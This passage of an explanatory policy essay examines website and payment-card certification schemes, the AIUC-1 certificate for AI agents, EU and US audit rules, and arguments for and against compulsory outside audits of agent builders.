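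TRUSTe (2006) rejected these conclusions, saying that 12% of applicants failed and every successful one had to change something first. That could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a scheme can improve each site it certifies and still attract sites that are worse than average. A fairer criticism is that SiteAdvisor did not test what TRUSTe certified. A site could follow TRUSTe's privacy rules and still send its users hundreds of emails. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which his paper discloses.

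Careful checks are hard to offer to everyone. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and its sites did somewhat better than average, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. But it had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications and later stopped accepting new applicants.

Online shops that take card payments have to meet a security standard, and most show that they do by passing remote scans and filling in a self-assessment questionnaire. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a test shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They had six commercial services scan it, fixed only what each service required, and asked for a certificate.

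All six services certified the shop while it still had between 7 and 25 of the 29 flaws, although the rules required shops to fix 26 of them. The two services that were not on the industry's approved list left the most flaws. Among the approved services, one that cost $2,995 a year left more flaws than one that cost $250.

Better detection would have solved only part of the problem. All six services detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, but only two required a fix.

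Rahaman and colleagues then ran a less intrusive scan of 1,203 real shops and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. They assumed, but did not confirm, that these shops were certified. The most common flaw, a missing check on scripts loaded from other sites, was less alarming than an open database.

The other six flaws in the test shop are the closest parallel to an agent's hidden code, because no outside scan could reveal them. They concerned how the shop stored data, such as keeping passwords in plain text. For these flaws, most shops only had to answer the questionnaire. An on-site audit might have caught them, but only the largest merchants were required to have one.

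### Certificates for AI agents

The best-known certificate for agents is AIUC-1. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society.

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the applicant fix them and tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. A separate audit firm then reviews the evidence. The technical tests recur every quarter and the audit every year. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised to do these audits.

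This is more thorough than a payment-card scan in that the auditor must review the live product's code, settings and logs, according to Sensiba, another audit firm. An auditor who did this well could find the folder company's missing prompts. But Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society.

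AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the applicant also decides which agent the certificate covers, with which tools and in which setting. The coding company Cursor, for example, passed after two rounds of tests with several thousand scenarios. Moras writes in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* that the tests used "a representative enterprise configuration". That is a sensible choice, but a customer who has turned off some safeguards is using a different configuration from the one the evaluators tested. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Cursor makes its full report available through its website.

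Zeltser is mainly concerned about conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. The applicant picks its own auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because claims on certified agents would cost them money. That argument is more convincing if AIUC would bear much of the loss itself.

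In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body that had contributed to the standard, announced that companies could display the certificate in its public registry of security information.

No independent study seems to have tested whether agents certified under AIUC-1 are safer than agents without the certification. A researcher could adapt the payment-card experiment by submitting an agent with planted faults, such as an approval prompt that shell commands bypass, and checking which faults remained when it passed.

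### What EU and US rules require

Most agent builders assess their own compliance, if the law requires an assessment at all. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, so a builder's duties depend largely on the agent's purpose. An agent that tidies office folders, for example, would probably not count as high-risk. For most uses that the Act does class as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it complies. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for certain biometric systems and for products that already needed it, such as many medical devices. The EU is still phasing in these duties.

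Companies that make general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice that helps them show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories must have independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed by January 2026. The code is for model providers, so it doesn't directly cover a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model.

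No US federal law requires agent builders in general to have an outside audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes that some proposed federal legislation would introduce audits for frontier AI companies. California's SB 53 requires the largest model developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Neither law is aimed at the many smaller companies that build agents.

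US consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive claims, so the folder company could face legal action over its promise about deletions. But a regulator would first have to discover that the promise was false, and MORSECORP's inflated security score went uncorrected for more than two years.

### Should outside audits be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory audits is that companies with weak guardrails are unlikely to volunteer for a strict audit when they can decline, or choose a lenient certificate and submit their best product. Publishing more information wouldn't fully solve this, because some details of a guardrail should stay secret and most customers couldn't interpret them anyway. Brundage and colleagues make a similar case for outside verification, but mostly propose encouraging it through government purchasing and insurance. Several of them, including two from AIUC, work for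 organisations that could carry out such audits.

A serious objection is that many small agent companies could not afford even the cheapest of the four audit levels, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might abandon products. They also estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. If a law suddenly required thousands of audits, many would probably be superficial. The payment-card industry illustrates this risk, since it requires scans of every merchant and accepts ones that cost $250 a year.

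But their figures are for examining leading AI companies, and testing one claim about one agent should cost far less. A law could also limit the duty to agents that can do serious damage, such as those that move large sums or control medical records. That would exempt most small builders, and it seems a better use of scarce auditors than checking everyone lightly.

Companies also worry about confidentiality, because an auditor who sees the code could leak trade secrets or help attackers. But businesses already show sensitive material to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Auditors of AI systems could likewise work at the company's offices on its own computers, and publish a shortened report while the board and regulators receive the full one. METR has read the unredacted version of one company's safety document and said publicly whether the redactions in the published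 version were reasonable. Protected hardware could eventually let auditors test a model while keeping both the tests and the model secret. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but can't remove it.

The objection that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them is harder to answer. A legal duty could make this worse by giving every company a reason to look for the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying auditors through insurers, an industry levy or a fund that a regulator controls. They also want a separate body to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They admit there is little evidence on which payment method works best, and they don't recommend one. Whoever pays, preventing companies from choosing their own auditors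 would probably help.

Finally, an audit can go out of date within days if, for instance, the company adds a tool. Quarterly tests like AIUC-1's shorten the time between checks, but a company can still change its model the day after a test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, so that the finding lapses automatically when those conditions change. Events such as a new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review, and software would monitor for smaller changes.

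Attestation could let customers check whether a company is still running the program that auditors examined. The audit certificate would list a measurement of that program. Any change to the measured code would produce a different measurement, so customers could see that the certificate no longer applied. This check wouldn't detect every change to the system, because a supplier can update a model on its own servers without changing the agent's code.
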